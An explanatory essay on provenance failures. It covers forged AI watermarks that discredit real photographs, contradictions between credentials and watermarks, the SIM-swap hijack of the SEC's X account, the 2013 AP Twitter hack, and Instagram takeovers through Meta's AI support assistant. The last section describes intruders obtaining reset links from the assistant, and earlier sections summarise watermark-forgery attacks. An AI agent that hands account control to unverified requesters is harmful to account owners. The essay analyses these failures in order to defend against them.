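Nikon's and Google's failures let AI images pass as photographs. A false AI watermark does the reverse and discredits a real photograph.

A watermark is compromised when somebody can put it on content that should not carry it. Removing a watermark, like stripping a credential, is a separate problem.

| How the mark got onto a real photograph | What a positive detection still proves | What could expose the error |
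|---|---|---|
| Someone put the photograph through a real marking service | The service processed the picture | The original file, or a record of what the service changed |
| Someone obtained the service's secret keys or encoder | Somebody with the secret marked the picture | Service logs with no matching request |
| Someone imitated the mark from outside | The picture contains the expected pattern | Service logs with no matching request |

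The detector returns the same result in all three cases. The logs could even mislead an investigator in the first case, because they would confirm that an AI service had handled the picture.

### How often forged marks pass

*PP-Mark* (2026) tested forgeries against Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, two published watermarking schemes that embed the mark while the AI model generates the image. The researchers set each detector so that 1% of clean images would trigger it, and tried 100 forgeries at each of three levels of computing effort. The Tree-Ring detector accepted 92% of forgeries at the lowest level and 97% at the other two. The Gaussian Shading detector accepted every forgery.

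The detector accepted forged watermarks nearly a hundred times as often as it mistakenly found a watermark in a clean image. These rates don't apply to Google's SynthID, which adds its watermark to a finished image.

Even well-hidden watermarks can be forged. *Reject and Report* (2026) discusses watermarks that no outsider can efficiently distinguish from unmarked images, even with many examples to compare. Forgery has worked against two such schemes. *IRIS* (2026) attributes the weakness of many schemes to marks that are unrelated to the image's content, which means detectors can't identify when a mark has been moved to another image.

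Making a watermark durable can also make it easier to forge. In the summer of 2026, a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread after he went into hospital. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the image's SynthID mark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms, and exposed the hoax. To find a mark in such copies, a detector must tolerate a good deal of damage. *SemBind* (2026) notes that, in schemes that mark a picture during generation, the same tolerance makes the detector more likely to accept an imperfect forgery. A forger may need only one marked image to start from.

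SemBind ties the watermark to the picture's subject, so the detector should reject a mark made for a picture of a dog if it appears on a photograph of a protest. In tests with four watermarking schemes, this substantially reduced the number of forgeries accepted. Operators still have to choose a setting that balances resistance to forgery against resistance to everyday damage, because increasing one reduces the other.

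Attackers have already found ways around some of these defences. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) notes that an earlier scheme, SEAL, ties its watermark to a caption describing the image, and that attacks can manipulate captions or get past SEAL's check. The paper proposes a scheme that lets the operator recover the exact original image from a marked one and uses a message authentication code to protect the information needed for recovery. An investigator could then compare a disputed picture with the original, but only with help from someone who has the secret key.

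Another defence is to use several keys. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes a service that chooses a key at random for each output. A forger who learns from many outputs tends to pick up traces of several keys, and the detector rejects any picture in which it finds more than one. In a preliminary image test with Tree-Ring, forgery succeeded every time against a single key but only 2% of the time against four.

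Forgeries passed the four-key check less often when the forger had more marked images to learn from. With five images, 45% passed, but their visual quality was poor. With 200 or more, only 2% passed. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested one scheme against one attack, repeated ten times, and a forger who knew about the defence might do better.

None of these defences helps if someone puts a real photograph through the marking service itself. The service then marks the photograph using a genuine key, and the mark fits the subject because it was made for that photograph.

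Recovery is also harder than it is for a camera. Young and colleagues advise operators to have a replacement watermark ready in case someone learns the old one. But forgeries will still pass if the detector keeps accepting the old mark, and every AI image that carries the old mark will lose its label if it doesn't. A trusted timestamp might separate the forgeries from those AI images, but a watermark usually lacks one.

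### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues illustrate reversal attacks with a scenario in which every technical component works properly. An attacker uses an AI tool to make a minor change to a real photograph. The tool adds its watermark and a signed credential, which accurately records that AI modified part of the picture.

A validator that reads only the watermark may label the picture as AI-generated or modified, which most people will take to mean fake. A better validator uses the watermark to find the credential, then shows a thumbnail of the original and highlights the area that changed, so viewers can see that the edit was trivial.

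Watermarks can end up on the wrong images without an attacker. Chawake (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone* that Apple had begun adding SynthID to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some AI-edited photos. Young and colleagues note that photo apps can also retouch a picture automatically, and the owner may never realise AI was involved.

Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a detected mark means Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the image. That wording is accurate, but it covers both an image of a wholly invented riot and a photo of a real one with a dust spot removed. Google has acknowledged that people can't use the mark to tell a new image from a modified one, according to *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full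 Fact.

Young and colleagues describe a related trick in which the AI label is on the right image. Someone generates a close imitation of a real photograph, has a detector correctly identify the imitation as synthetic, and uses the result to dispute the original. Binding an AI watermark more tightly to its image would not prevent this. Young and colleagues propose digitally signing the original, which they call the only protection that can be trusted against such claims.

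In the second scenario, the attacker instead makes an AI image look authentic by signing it with a stolen certificate. In the third, the attacker changes the unsigned date on a real photograph so that an old disaster seems current or a current event seems old. A validator can avoid spreading the false date by displaying only signed metadata.

Because of these scenarios, Young and colleagues recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results and clearly distinguish any weaker results they do show. Forensic investigators would still have access to weaker signals, such as a watermark whose stored credential doesn't match the file.

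The McConnell hoax is a good argument against applying this too strictly. A screenshot has neither the original credential nor the original bytes, so the watermark could not have led to an exact match. A validator that showed only high-confidence results would have reported nothing about a fake that Google's watermark correctly identified. It seems better to show the watermark result and state plainly that it may reflect a minor edit, especially if someone has come forward as the photographer.

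### A credential and a watermark that disagree

An image's credential and watermark can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* studied AI images with an accurate watermark and a misleading credential. The signer had left out the statement that AI made the image, without stealing a key or forging a watermark. The researchers say the C2PA specification allows this omission.

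The researchers, from Case Western Reserve University and the University of California, Los Angeles, generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model. They prepared these in four ways:

| Watermark | Credential | What the combination suggests | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing either way | 500 |
| AI mark | None | AI image without a signed history | 500 |
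| AI mark | Discloses that AI made the image | Honestly labelled AI image | 500 |
| AI mark | Records only an edit in a photo editor | Contradiction | 500 |

They then made three more sets of 500 contradictory images, compressing the pictures, cropping them or simulating a screenshot before signing. This brought the total to 3,500.

For the watermark, they used Pixel Seal, a system from Meta that hides 256 bits in a finished picture. If $b_i$ is a bit that they embedded and $\hat b_i$ the bit that the decoder read, the score is the share of bits that match:

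$$A = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf{1}[\hat b_i = b_i].$$

A decoder guessing at random would score about 0.5, and the researchers counted a mark as present above 0.75. If the guesses were independent coin tosses, matches would average 128 out of 256, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold of 192 is eight standard deviations above that average, so an accidental match should be extremely rare.

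The unmarked images scored 0.502 on average and the marked ones 0.999. Cropping and the simulated screenshot lowered the marked images' scores somewhat, but none scored below 0.90.

The researchers also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The site labelled the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest credential, but as human-edited, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one. The only warning for the misleading credential was about the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed the certificate themselves. In C2PA's terms, the credential was Valid but not Trusted. The researchers expect that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning, but they did not test one.

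In the proposed cross-check, software reads both the credential and the watermark. It flags an image if the credential is valid but doesn't disclose AI, and the watermark indicates AI. It flagged all 2,000 contradictory images and none of the other 1,500.

This score shows that Pixel Seal survived the processing, but it is weak evidence of how the check would perform in a newsroom. The researchers controlled the signing and the detection, and knew which watermark to look for. A newsroom would need access to a detector for every watermark in common use. If the mark had not survived, the check would have found a valid credential and nothing to contradict it.

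Every picture in the study came from an AI model. The researchers did not test signed photographs without a watermark, the group an honest photojournalist's pictures should fall into, so the study provides no false-alarm rate for real photographs.

A contradiction between the watermark and the signed record also doesn't show which one is wrong. The study calls a picture with an AI watermark and a signed record of ordinary editing an "authenticated fake", which was correct here because the watermark was accurate. But if someone put a false AI watermark on a real photograph and exported it from an editor that signs it with a record of ordinary editing, the same check would label the photograph a fake. A neutral label such as "the records disagree" would be safer, and a person could then look for the original.

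Adding a watermark changes an image's pixels, so the camera's signature no longer matches the marked copy. The photographer's original file should still have a valid signature and no watermark, which is another reason for photographers to keep their originals.

The researchers also suggest requiring editing software to check for a watermark before it signs a picture, which would catch careless or dishonest omissions. But if the watermark is false, the software might copy the error into the signed credential, and the two records would then agree on something untrue. So the software should record that it detected a watermark, without stating that AI made the picture.

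### When a second layer helps

A second layer of evidence is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the first. Jia and colleagues require this of any layered system, because signals that look independent may fail together.

Suppose an attacker can put a false AI credential on a real photograph in 1% of attempts, and a false AI watermark in 1%. These numbers are invented. If the failures are independent, both happen in 0.01% of attempts. Now let $c$ be the chance that one cause, such as control of a service that applies both marks, defeats both layers at once, and let $r$ be the chance that each layer otherwise fails by itself:

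$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1-c)\,r^2.$$

If the common cause accounts for half of each layer's failures, $c$ is 0.5% and $r$ is also about 0.5%.

| Rule for labelling a picture as AI | False labels if the layers fail independently | False labels if half the failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Either mark is enough | 1.99% | 1.50% |
| Both marks must be present | 0.01% | 0.50% |

When both layers share a common cause of failure, requiring both marks lets through fifty times as many false labels as it would if the layers were independent. The table also shows that adding a second layer can increase the risk. If either mark alone is enough to discredit the photograph, the attacker has two chances, and the risk nearly doubles even when the layers are independent.

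A platform mainly worried about AI images that have lost a mark will prefer to accept either mark as evidence, since the other may have survived. A newsroom worried about false accusations should require both marks, or at least investigate before relying on one.

OpenAI has applied both SynthID watermarks and C2PA metadata to its images since May 2026, The Next Web reported. An intruder who controlled a service like this could have it put both marks on a real photograph, so finding both would be hardly stronger evidence than finding one. There is no public sign that this has happened at OpenAI. But a customer who edits a real photograph with such a service may get both marks legitimately.

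Several companies also share the same watermarking technology. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as partners whose AI-generated media Google's public detector can recognise. They may not all share one secret, however. When the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories (2026) examined the tools in July, identifying ChatGPT's images required OpenAI's own detector. A leak at one company might therefore leave the others' watermarks secure, but a fault in a common detector could affect them all.

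Young and colleagues have a stronger case for linking the two layers than the extra evidence alone would give them, because each signal can expose an error in another. If a forger copies a watermark from one picture to another, the watermark leads to the first picture's stored manifest, whose hash does not match the second picture. The validator can also compare fingerprints, which should differ if the pictures look different.

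Exact matching is also the main limitation of this approach. If a platform has recompressed the picture, the watermark may survive but the hash won't match, so the result is no longer high-confidence. This will affect many pictures in social media feeds.

The link also depends on the service that creates the manifest. Young and colleagues consider a signed description reliable when generation and signing both take place in a well-protected data centre. This is reasonable, because such a service can determine whether it generated the picture. But if an intruder controls the service, the watermark can lead to a false manifest with a matching hash, and the validator will report high confidence. Keeping the signing system under separate control from the watermarking system would help, provided the signing system checks what it receives before signing it.

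### Giving people a reason to dismiss a real photograph

A false AI result is useful to anyone who wants to deny what a photograph shows. *Reject and Report* connects false watermarks with the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when people know convincing fakes exist. A politician can call an embarrassing picture fake, but a positive result from an official detector makes the denial much more credible. Young and colleagues say people are increasingly using AI detection results to dismiss authentic content, and cite an article about Iran.

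*We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website for Google's detector on 7 October 2026, which made such results easier to obtain. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

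There is no evidence that anyone forged these marks. A software fault or an unnoticed AI edit could explain the results. Ordinary false alarms seem less likely, unless Full Fact checked many pictures. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Gowal and colleagues used in their benchmark, checking about 5,000 unmarked images would produce five false alarms on average. Google may use a different threshold for the public tool.

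The interface can also give a wrong answer about a picture that has no watermark. Lead Stories tested the SynthID check in Gemini, Google's chatbot, with an AI image of a robot and a real photograph of a fact-checker. Gemini mixed up results within the same conversation, and under some conditions gave both false positives and false negatives. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reported that in January Gemini had given contradictory answers about a doctored photograph of an arrested activist that the White House had posted. A chatbot should therefore pass on the detector's result unchanged and keep it separate from its own inferences from the picture or the conversation.

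Berg (2026) complained to Google in February that SynthID's detector had flagged authentic photographs. He argued that the errors most affected professionals who use advanced editing techniques, and that platforms might automatically suppress their work. His account alone does not establish how common the problem is, but his concern about automatic suppression is sound for any platform that checks every upload.

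False results also come from AI detectors that look for general signs of AI instead of a deliberate watermark. One such detector, from the company Hive, classified a real video filmed in a café as AI-generated, apparently misled by a filter or a light edit that blurred the background. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, examined the video, and it took a comparison with other pictures and videos from the same place to confirm that it was real.

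That comparison was possible because other people had recorded the same café. A lone witness to a shooting may have no other recordings to compare, and anyone who wants to dismiss the witness's picture needs only a screenshot of the detector's result. If the operator later corrects the detector, the screenshot will still show the old result.

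## The SEC's hijacked X account and the false bitcoin announcement

On 9 January 2024, an intruder used the verified X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to falsely announce that the agency had approved spot bitcoin exchange-traded funds. These funds hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges, so people can invest in bitcoin through an ordinary broker.

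### From the false post to the correction

The SEC (2024) gave the times, all Eastern, in statements on its website:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 4:00 pm | The intruder gains access to the account |
| 4:11 pm | The false approval appears |
| About 4:13 pm | The intruder posts only "$BTC", a symbol for bitcoin, and later deletes it |
| 4:26 pm | SEC staff warn the public through the X account of the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler |
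| 4:42 pm | Staff, having deleted the false post, publish a correction on the hijacked account |
| Between 4:40 and 5:30 pm | The intruder loses access |

The SEC took 15 minutes to contradict the announcement anywhere, and about half an hour to post a correction on the hijacked account. The intruder may still have had access when staff posted that correction. Someone who had seen both posts could not have told from the account alone which one was real. The earlier warning on Gensler's account was more useful because it came through a different login.

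Bitcoin rose by about 2.5% after the false announcement, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Statement on the SEC’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2024). The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* reports that the price rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected the announcement. Deleting the post could not help anyone who had bought near the top.

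### A phone number and a missing second check

The intruders got the SEC's mobile carrier to transfer the X account's phone number to a device they controlled, then used the number to reset the password.

X said nobody had breached its systems, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The SEC found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. Both statements can be true, because X accepted control of a phone number as proof of account ownership, and the weak point was the carrier's procedure for transferring numbers. A platform's own recovery process can also be the weak point, as when intruders seized Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant.

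The account also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. X's support staff had switched it off in July 2023 at the SEC's request because employees had trouble getting into the account. It stayed off until after the hijacking. Axios' *SEC says "SIM swap" attack behind recent social media hack* (2024) notes that the request came after X had made text-message codes a paid feature.

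According to the Inspector General's statement, the hacker got in because the second check was missing. That explanation is fair if the check would have used an app or a physical security key. A code sent by text message would probably have gone to the intruders, because they already had the number. Password recovery and the second check would then have failed for the same reason, as an AI watermark and a credential can when the same service applies both. The SEC did not specify which kind of check it had used before July 2023.

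The FBI arrested Eric Council Jr., an Alabama man, in October 2024 for his part in taking over the phone number. His co-conspirators had published the post. Council pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft and access device fraud. That May, a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to forfeit $50,000, roughly what he admitted receiving for such work, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*. Prosecutors said the purpose was to manipulate the price of bitcoin, but they did not mention any trading profits in either of their two announcements of the sentence.

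### Why the post was believable

The badge proved that the account belonged to the SEC, which was true before, during and after the hijacking. It had never verified who was posting, so X had no false statement to withdraw, whereas Nikon could at least revoke the certificates its camera had used improperly.

The false post also fitted what readers already knew. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that anticipation of an approval had been mounting, and the Commission did approve the funds the next day in a split vote. Checking a surprising claim against other news, which is usually good advice, would have made this one more convincing. Outsiders could not contradict the post either, since only people at the SEC knew for certain whether the Commission had made a decision.

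Checking the SEC's website would have exposed the false announcement. The agency publishes its decisions there first and says that its social media posts "only amplify" them, so an approval that appeared only on X was suspicious. The bare "$BTC" was also suspicious, because a regulator has little reason to post it. But a trader who stopped to look for such signs risked paying more if the news was true.

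### The Associated Press account in 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers. At 1:07 pm they posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell from 14,698 to 14,555 in the three minutes after the tweet appeared, according to CBS New York's *Associated Press Twitter Account Hack Sends Dow Plunging Briefly* (2013). This was a drop of about 1%. Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* reported that the companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. Oil prices and government bond yields also fell.

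The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 pm that the tweet was false. Share prices had recovered by 1:18, eleven minutes after the tweet appeared. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, when the market had already recovered.

The AP had two advantages over the SEC. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out that the false report never appeared on the AP's news wire, the separate service that supplies other media, so an editor with access to the wire could check the tweet against it. The claim was also about the White House, which is full of reporters and officials, and the president's spokesman could quickly deny it from there.

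| | AP, 2013 | SEC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First correction | After 5 minutes | After 15 minutes |
| Who else could disprove the claim | The White House and reporters there | Almost nobody outside the SEC |
| Where a genuine report should also have appeared | The AP's news wire | The SEC's website |
| Market movement | Shares fell about 1% and recovered within 11 minutes | Bitcoin rose about 2.5%, then fell by more than it had gained |

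The AP's report was much harder to believe than the SEC's, yet it still moved prices. A simple model helps to explain why. Let $p$ be the probability that traders give an event before a post, $p'$ the probability they give it afterwards, and $D$ the percentage difference the event would make to the price. The price should then change by roughly

$$\Delta \approx (p' - p)\,D.$$

Suppose that bitcoin would be worth 10% more with an approval than without one, and that traders already considered approval 75% likely. Even if they all believed the post completely, the price would rise by only 2.5%, because it already reflected most of the good news. Suppose also that a real attack on the White House would take 10% off share prices. Traders had no reason to expect one, so $p$ was close to zero, and prices would fall 1% if traders gave the report only a 10% chance of being true. The figures for $D$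 and the chance of approval are invented, but they show why a shocking report can move prices even if most people doubt it, while an expected announcement has less effect because it tells traders little new.

The model leaves out traders who doubted the report but sold because they expected others to sell. It also leaves out trading software, which some traders blamed for the speed of the 2013 fall. Bloomberg's trading terminals had begun showing tweets earlier that year, and they displayed the false one. But *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, a study of the episode, says it is hard to establish what the software contributed, because the event was so fast and the companies keep their algorithms secret.

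Bitcoin also fell further after the correction than the model predicts, since the denial should only have returned the price to where it started. Some traders may have taken the denial as a bad sign for the approval.

The Syrian Electronic Army, a group supporting President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility for the AP hack. In 2016 the Justice Department unsealed charges covering it, but two of the accused were still at large when The Washington Times (2018) reported their indictment. Gensler chaired the US derivatives regulator at the time of the AP hack, and the SEC when its account was hijacked eleven years later. A week after the AP hack, he said that it underlined the need to look at rules for automated trading, according to Fox Business' *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*.

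### Would a signed announcement have helped?

If the SEC had digitally signed every announcement of a decision, the intruders could still have posted the false approval, but they could not have signed it unless they also controlled the signing key. The SEC would have to keep permission to sign separate from permission to post. For example, the press office could post a link to a signed decision, but only the office that records the Commission's votes could sign one.

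The separation has to cover recovery too. If an employee who loses access to the key can get it back through the same phone number, someone who steals that number can still get into both the account and the key. In July 2023, SEC staff who couldn't get into an account removed a protection and left it off. They might do the same if a signing system failed on the morning of a major decision.

Readers must also expect a signature, or its absence won't tell them anything. Take a reader who, before looking for a signature, considers an approval on the SEC's account ten times as likely to be genuine as false. If the SEC signs a share $s$ of its genuine announcements and an intruder can never sign, then

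$$P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{unsigned}) = \frac{10(1-s)}{10(1-s)+1}.$$

| Share of genuine announcements with a signature | Chance that an unsigned one is genuine |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 40% | 86% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

An agency that signs fewer than half of its announcements gets almost no protection against a hijacker, who can leave the signature out. Signing nearly all of them makes an unsigned post suspicious, even when readers have been expecting the news. But the calculation assumes that readers know the SEC's habits and check for a signature before they act.

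The SEC's website already offers much of this. Browsers check the site's certificate, and access to the SEC's X account doesn't let anyone publish there. But a signature can stay with the text wherever people copy it, and software can check it in a fraction of a second. Trading firms and news terminals would probably benefit most, because they could automatically ignore an unsigned decision. Few ordinary readers who don't check the website would check a signature.

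A signature would also have helped with the correction. At 4:42 pm, the SEC was using an account that the intruder might still have been able to use, and a signature on the denial would have shown that it came from the agency.

None of this protects against a mistaken signer. An intruder in the press office's systems could get a false approval signed, much as Horshack got a Nikon to sign a picture it had not taken, so whoever holds the key should check each announcement against the record of the vote before signing it. The signed text should include the date and the decision, so that nobody can pass off an old approval as a new one. If staff sign a decision in advance to save time, a leak could release it before the Commission has voted.

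### What official bodies have changed

Two days after the hijacking, US senators Wyden and Lummis (2024) asked the SEC's Inspector General to investigate the agency's apparent failure to follow good security practice. By 22 January, the SEC had multi-factor authentication on all its social media accounts that offered it. A later evaluation for the SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the agency's overall information security had improved since fiscal year 2024, although older recommendations were still open.

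Practice varied across the rest of the US government. CyberScoop's *A tangled mess* reported that when journalists asked federal agencies in January 2024 whether they had to use multi-factor authentication on social media, nobody could give a definitive answer. The Defense Department had required it since April 2023, and the Labor Department since sometime that year. NASA already required it and reminded its staff of the rules after the SEC's failure. But neither NASA nor Labor had received new guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises civilian agencies on security.

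Part of the difficulty is legal. A 2022 White House memo requires agencies to use strong multi-factor authentication throughout their "enterprise", and Jeremy Grant, a former federal identity official, thought the requirement should cover X accounts. Grant Schneider, a former federal chief information security officer, doubted that the White House budget office or CISA had the authority to direct how agencies secure accounts on outside platforms, because the underlying law concerns federal information systems. Jeremy Grant's reading makes more sense as policy, since an agency's audience doesn't care who owns the server. Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

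The Environmental Protection Agency has a more promising arrangement. Its staff post through a management tool and log in with a government identity card or Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. This ties posting to individual employees, though the account's recovery process on X would still need separate protection.

In March 2026, intruders took over at least ten Syrian government accounts on X, including those of the central bank and the General Secretariat of the Presidency, according to Siraj, a Syrian investigative outlet. Pro-Israel messages appeared on several of the accounts before the government recovered them. Few readers would have mistaken these messages for official policy, but a plausible statement about the currency from the central bank's account could have done more damage.

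The responsible ministry promised binding controls for official accounts. A month later, in Citizen Lab's *The Hack That Exposed Syria’s Sweeping Security Failures* (2026), the researcher Noura Aljizawi said the cause was still unknown but pointed to "very poor digital security practices". Losing ten accounts at once also makes a correction harder. The SEC could warn people through Gensler's account because the intruder apparently controlled only one of the agency's accounts. If a Syrian ministry had posted a warning through another ministry's account, it could not have been sure that readers would believe it.

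## Instagram accounts seized through Meta's AI support assistant

The SEC's intruders had to get a phone number from a mobile carrier before they could get into the agency's X account. In the spring of 2026, intruders took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's own account recovery system.

The takeovers became public on Sunday 31 May, when new posts appeared on the Instagram account of the Obama White House. The account has 2.4 million followers, and its last genuine post was from 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office, according to TRT World. The most prominent new post was an AI-generated image with a caption that claimed, in translation, that Shiites now controlled the White House.

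That evening, Iranian propaganda appeared on the Instagram account of Chief Master Sergeant John Bentivegna, the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. CP24's *Hackers breach senior U.S. Space Force official’s Instagram account* reported that one video combined images of Ali Larijani, an Iranian security official killed in that year's war, with audio of "Hanoi Hannah", a Vietnam War propagandist, telling American soldiers to "leave a sinking ship". Bentivegna warned colleagues on Facebook not to click on anything his Instagram account had posted. Meta later said that intruders might also have reached Facebook accounts connected to a stolen Instagram account, so the Space Force's confirmation was better evidence than his Facebook post.

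Other reported victims include the cosmetics chain Sephora and Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work for Meta. Many of the thieves probably had no political aim. The hackers who publicised the method said they had used it to take short, rare usernames with a combined resale value of more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

### A missing check on an email address

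Meta built the AI support assistant to improve its account support. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company admitted that this support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced tests of the assistant. Meta launched it widely in March, when it could reset passwords and typically responded in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). Help for people who couldn't log in was at first limited to selected cases in the United States and Canada.

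Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the company's explanation. When someone requested a password reset, the system sent the reset link without properly checking that the email address they supplied belonged to the account. Meta blamed a bug in "a separate code path" and said the AI-assisted tool itself had "functioned as intended".

That description is generous for a tool whose purpose was to return accounts to their owners, but it bears on how much of the blame belongs to AI. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. If Meta's explanation is right, the attackers didn't have to persuade the chatbot, and an ordinary web form with the same missing check would have sent the same links. A chatbot that was much harder to persuade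 would have been safe only until someone found a way to persuade it.

The assistant was another confused deputy, like the Z6 III. The check belongs in the software that sends the link, where no conversation can affect it. Automation probably made the damage worse. A human support agent who couldn't check an address might still have refused some of the requests, but Meta's system made the same mistake every time until somebody switched it off.

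### How many accounts

The intrusions began on 17 April, Meta discovered them on 31 May, and they affected 20,225 people in total, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). That averages about 450 people a day over 45 days, but the pace was probably uneven because instructions spread widely on the messaging service Telegram only at the end of that period.

this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* put the number at "at least" 20,225, which gets it backwards. Meta counted accounts that met three conditions: somebody had reset the password through the tool, the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication (a second check after the password), and an unauthorised person had probably got in. Some of those people may have been the real owners, so Meta called its count an upper bound.

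It is unclear from the Maine listing whether the total of 20,225 is worldwide, but the state figures suggest that it includes other countries. Meta reported 30 people in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 3.4 million inhabitants. At the same rate, the whole United States would have had roughly 6,700 victims, a third of the total. An estimate from two small states is rough, but their rates would have to be far below the national average for all the victims to be American.

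This failure went unnoticed for longer than the SEC and AP hijackings did. Those intruders posted something dramatic at once, and the account owners contradicted them within minutes. Most of the Instagram thieves apparently drew less attention, and Meta found the fault only on the day that others defaced famous accounts and the method was circulating widely on Telegram.

### Did two-factor authentication hold?

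Early commentary said that it had not. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called it "fully bypassed", the Miami Herald's *Instagram Hack Includes Obama White House Account* reported on 1 June. An Instagram user quoted in the same article said intruders had taken "verified, locked down accounts".

Later evidence, however, suggests that two-factor authentication blocked these logins. Meta told Nebraska that an intruder with a new password could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. The hackers who published the method also said that it failed against accounts with a second check. Their admission is stronger evidence than Meta's assurance because they had an incentive to exaggerate what they could do.

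Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* contains a likely explanation for the confusion. People could request a password reset even for a protected account. Anyone who saw this might reasonably have thought the protection had failed, but someone with a new password would still have to pass the second check.

Meta's count of 20,225 accounts excludes those with two-factor authentication by definition, so it can't show whether intruders entered any of them. No confirmed case of this has become public.

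Krebs on Security wrote that even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped these intruders. Unlike the intruders in the SEC case, they hadn't taken over the owner's phone number.

### What Meta changed

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the reset links that the faulty code produced. It then required a security check for every account that might have been affected and told the owners to choose new passwords. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that attacks apparently continued after Meta announced a fix. Meta's own timeline ends on 31 May, and the public evidence doesn't show which version is right.

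In the letter of 5 June, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. A week later, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) told affected users that it had fixed the bug and recommended enabling two-factor authentication. Meta announced no plan to require it, even for prominent accounts.

It is unclear whether the recovery tool is running again. An undated Meta support page advertises an assistant that can reset passwords and help people regain access, and doesn't mention the incident.

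### An account is as secure as its easiest recovery route

Let $c_0$ be the difficulty of breaking in through the normal login, and $c_1,\dots,c_n$ the difficulty of each way of recovering the account, such as by email, by phone or through a support assistant. An intruder can choose among them, so the difficulty of taking the account is

$$C = \min(c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n).$$

Adding a recovery route can therefore only lower $C$ or leave it unchanged. A long password raises only $c_0$, which doesn't help if the support assistant is easier to get past. A second check adds its own difficulty to every route except one that also lets an attacker switch it off.

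Weak account recovery undermines verification badges in the same way. If a platform checks a passport before granting a badge but later gives the account to anyone who can receive an email, the badge is then no more reliable than the email check. Recovering a badged account should require at least as much proof of identity as getting the badge did.

That standard is hard to apply to the accounts that matter most. Meta had added an optional selfie video to its recovery methods in 2025, and Orosz argued that AI-generated video makes such checks useless. The video can still have some value as one piece of evidence among several, but anyone can find enough footage of a well-known politician to imitate them. An institution has no face to check, so for a government office or a company, the platform needs named people it can contact through a channel it set up in advance.

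The badge also stays on the account when someone else takes control, because the platform treats the takeover as the owner regaining access and has no reason to review the badge. Public reports do not establish whether the Obama White House or Bentivegna accounts had badges when they were seized. Meta's published list of repairs covers passwords, links and logins, but not badges.

An AI label on the Obama White House image would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the account had been hijacked, since official accounts post altered pictures too. The White House had done so that January with a photograph of an arrested activist. A label for AI images also would not have helped with the old wartime audio on Bentivegna's account. People noticed both hijackings because the messages were absurd, so a hijacker who posted a believable picture with a dull caption might have gone unnoticed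 for much longer.

### Delays and warnings

Locked-out owners already struggle to recover their accounts. NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta* describes people turning to state officials because they couldn't get help from Meta. One user quoted by CPO Magazine had spent six hours trying to reach a human and received four broken links from Meta's support AI. Part of the burden of any new safeguard will fall on people like these, most of whom have done nothing wrong beyond losing a phone.

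The obvious safeguard is to delay completing a recovery and meanwhile alert the owner at the old email address and phone number. A reader commenting on the Krebs article had received several emails from Instagram the week before about trouble logging in, guessed that somebody was trying to reset the password, and turned on multi-factor authentication. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that an alert can prompt an owner who reads it to secure the account.

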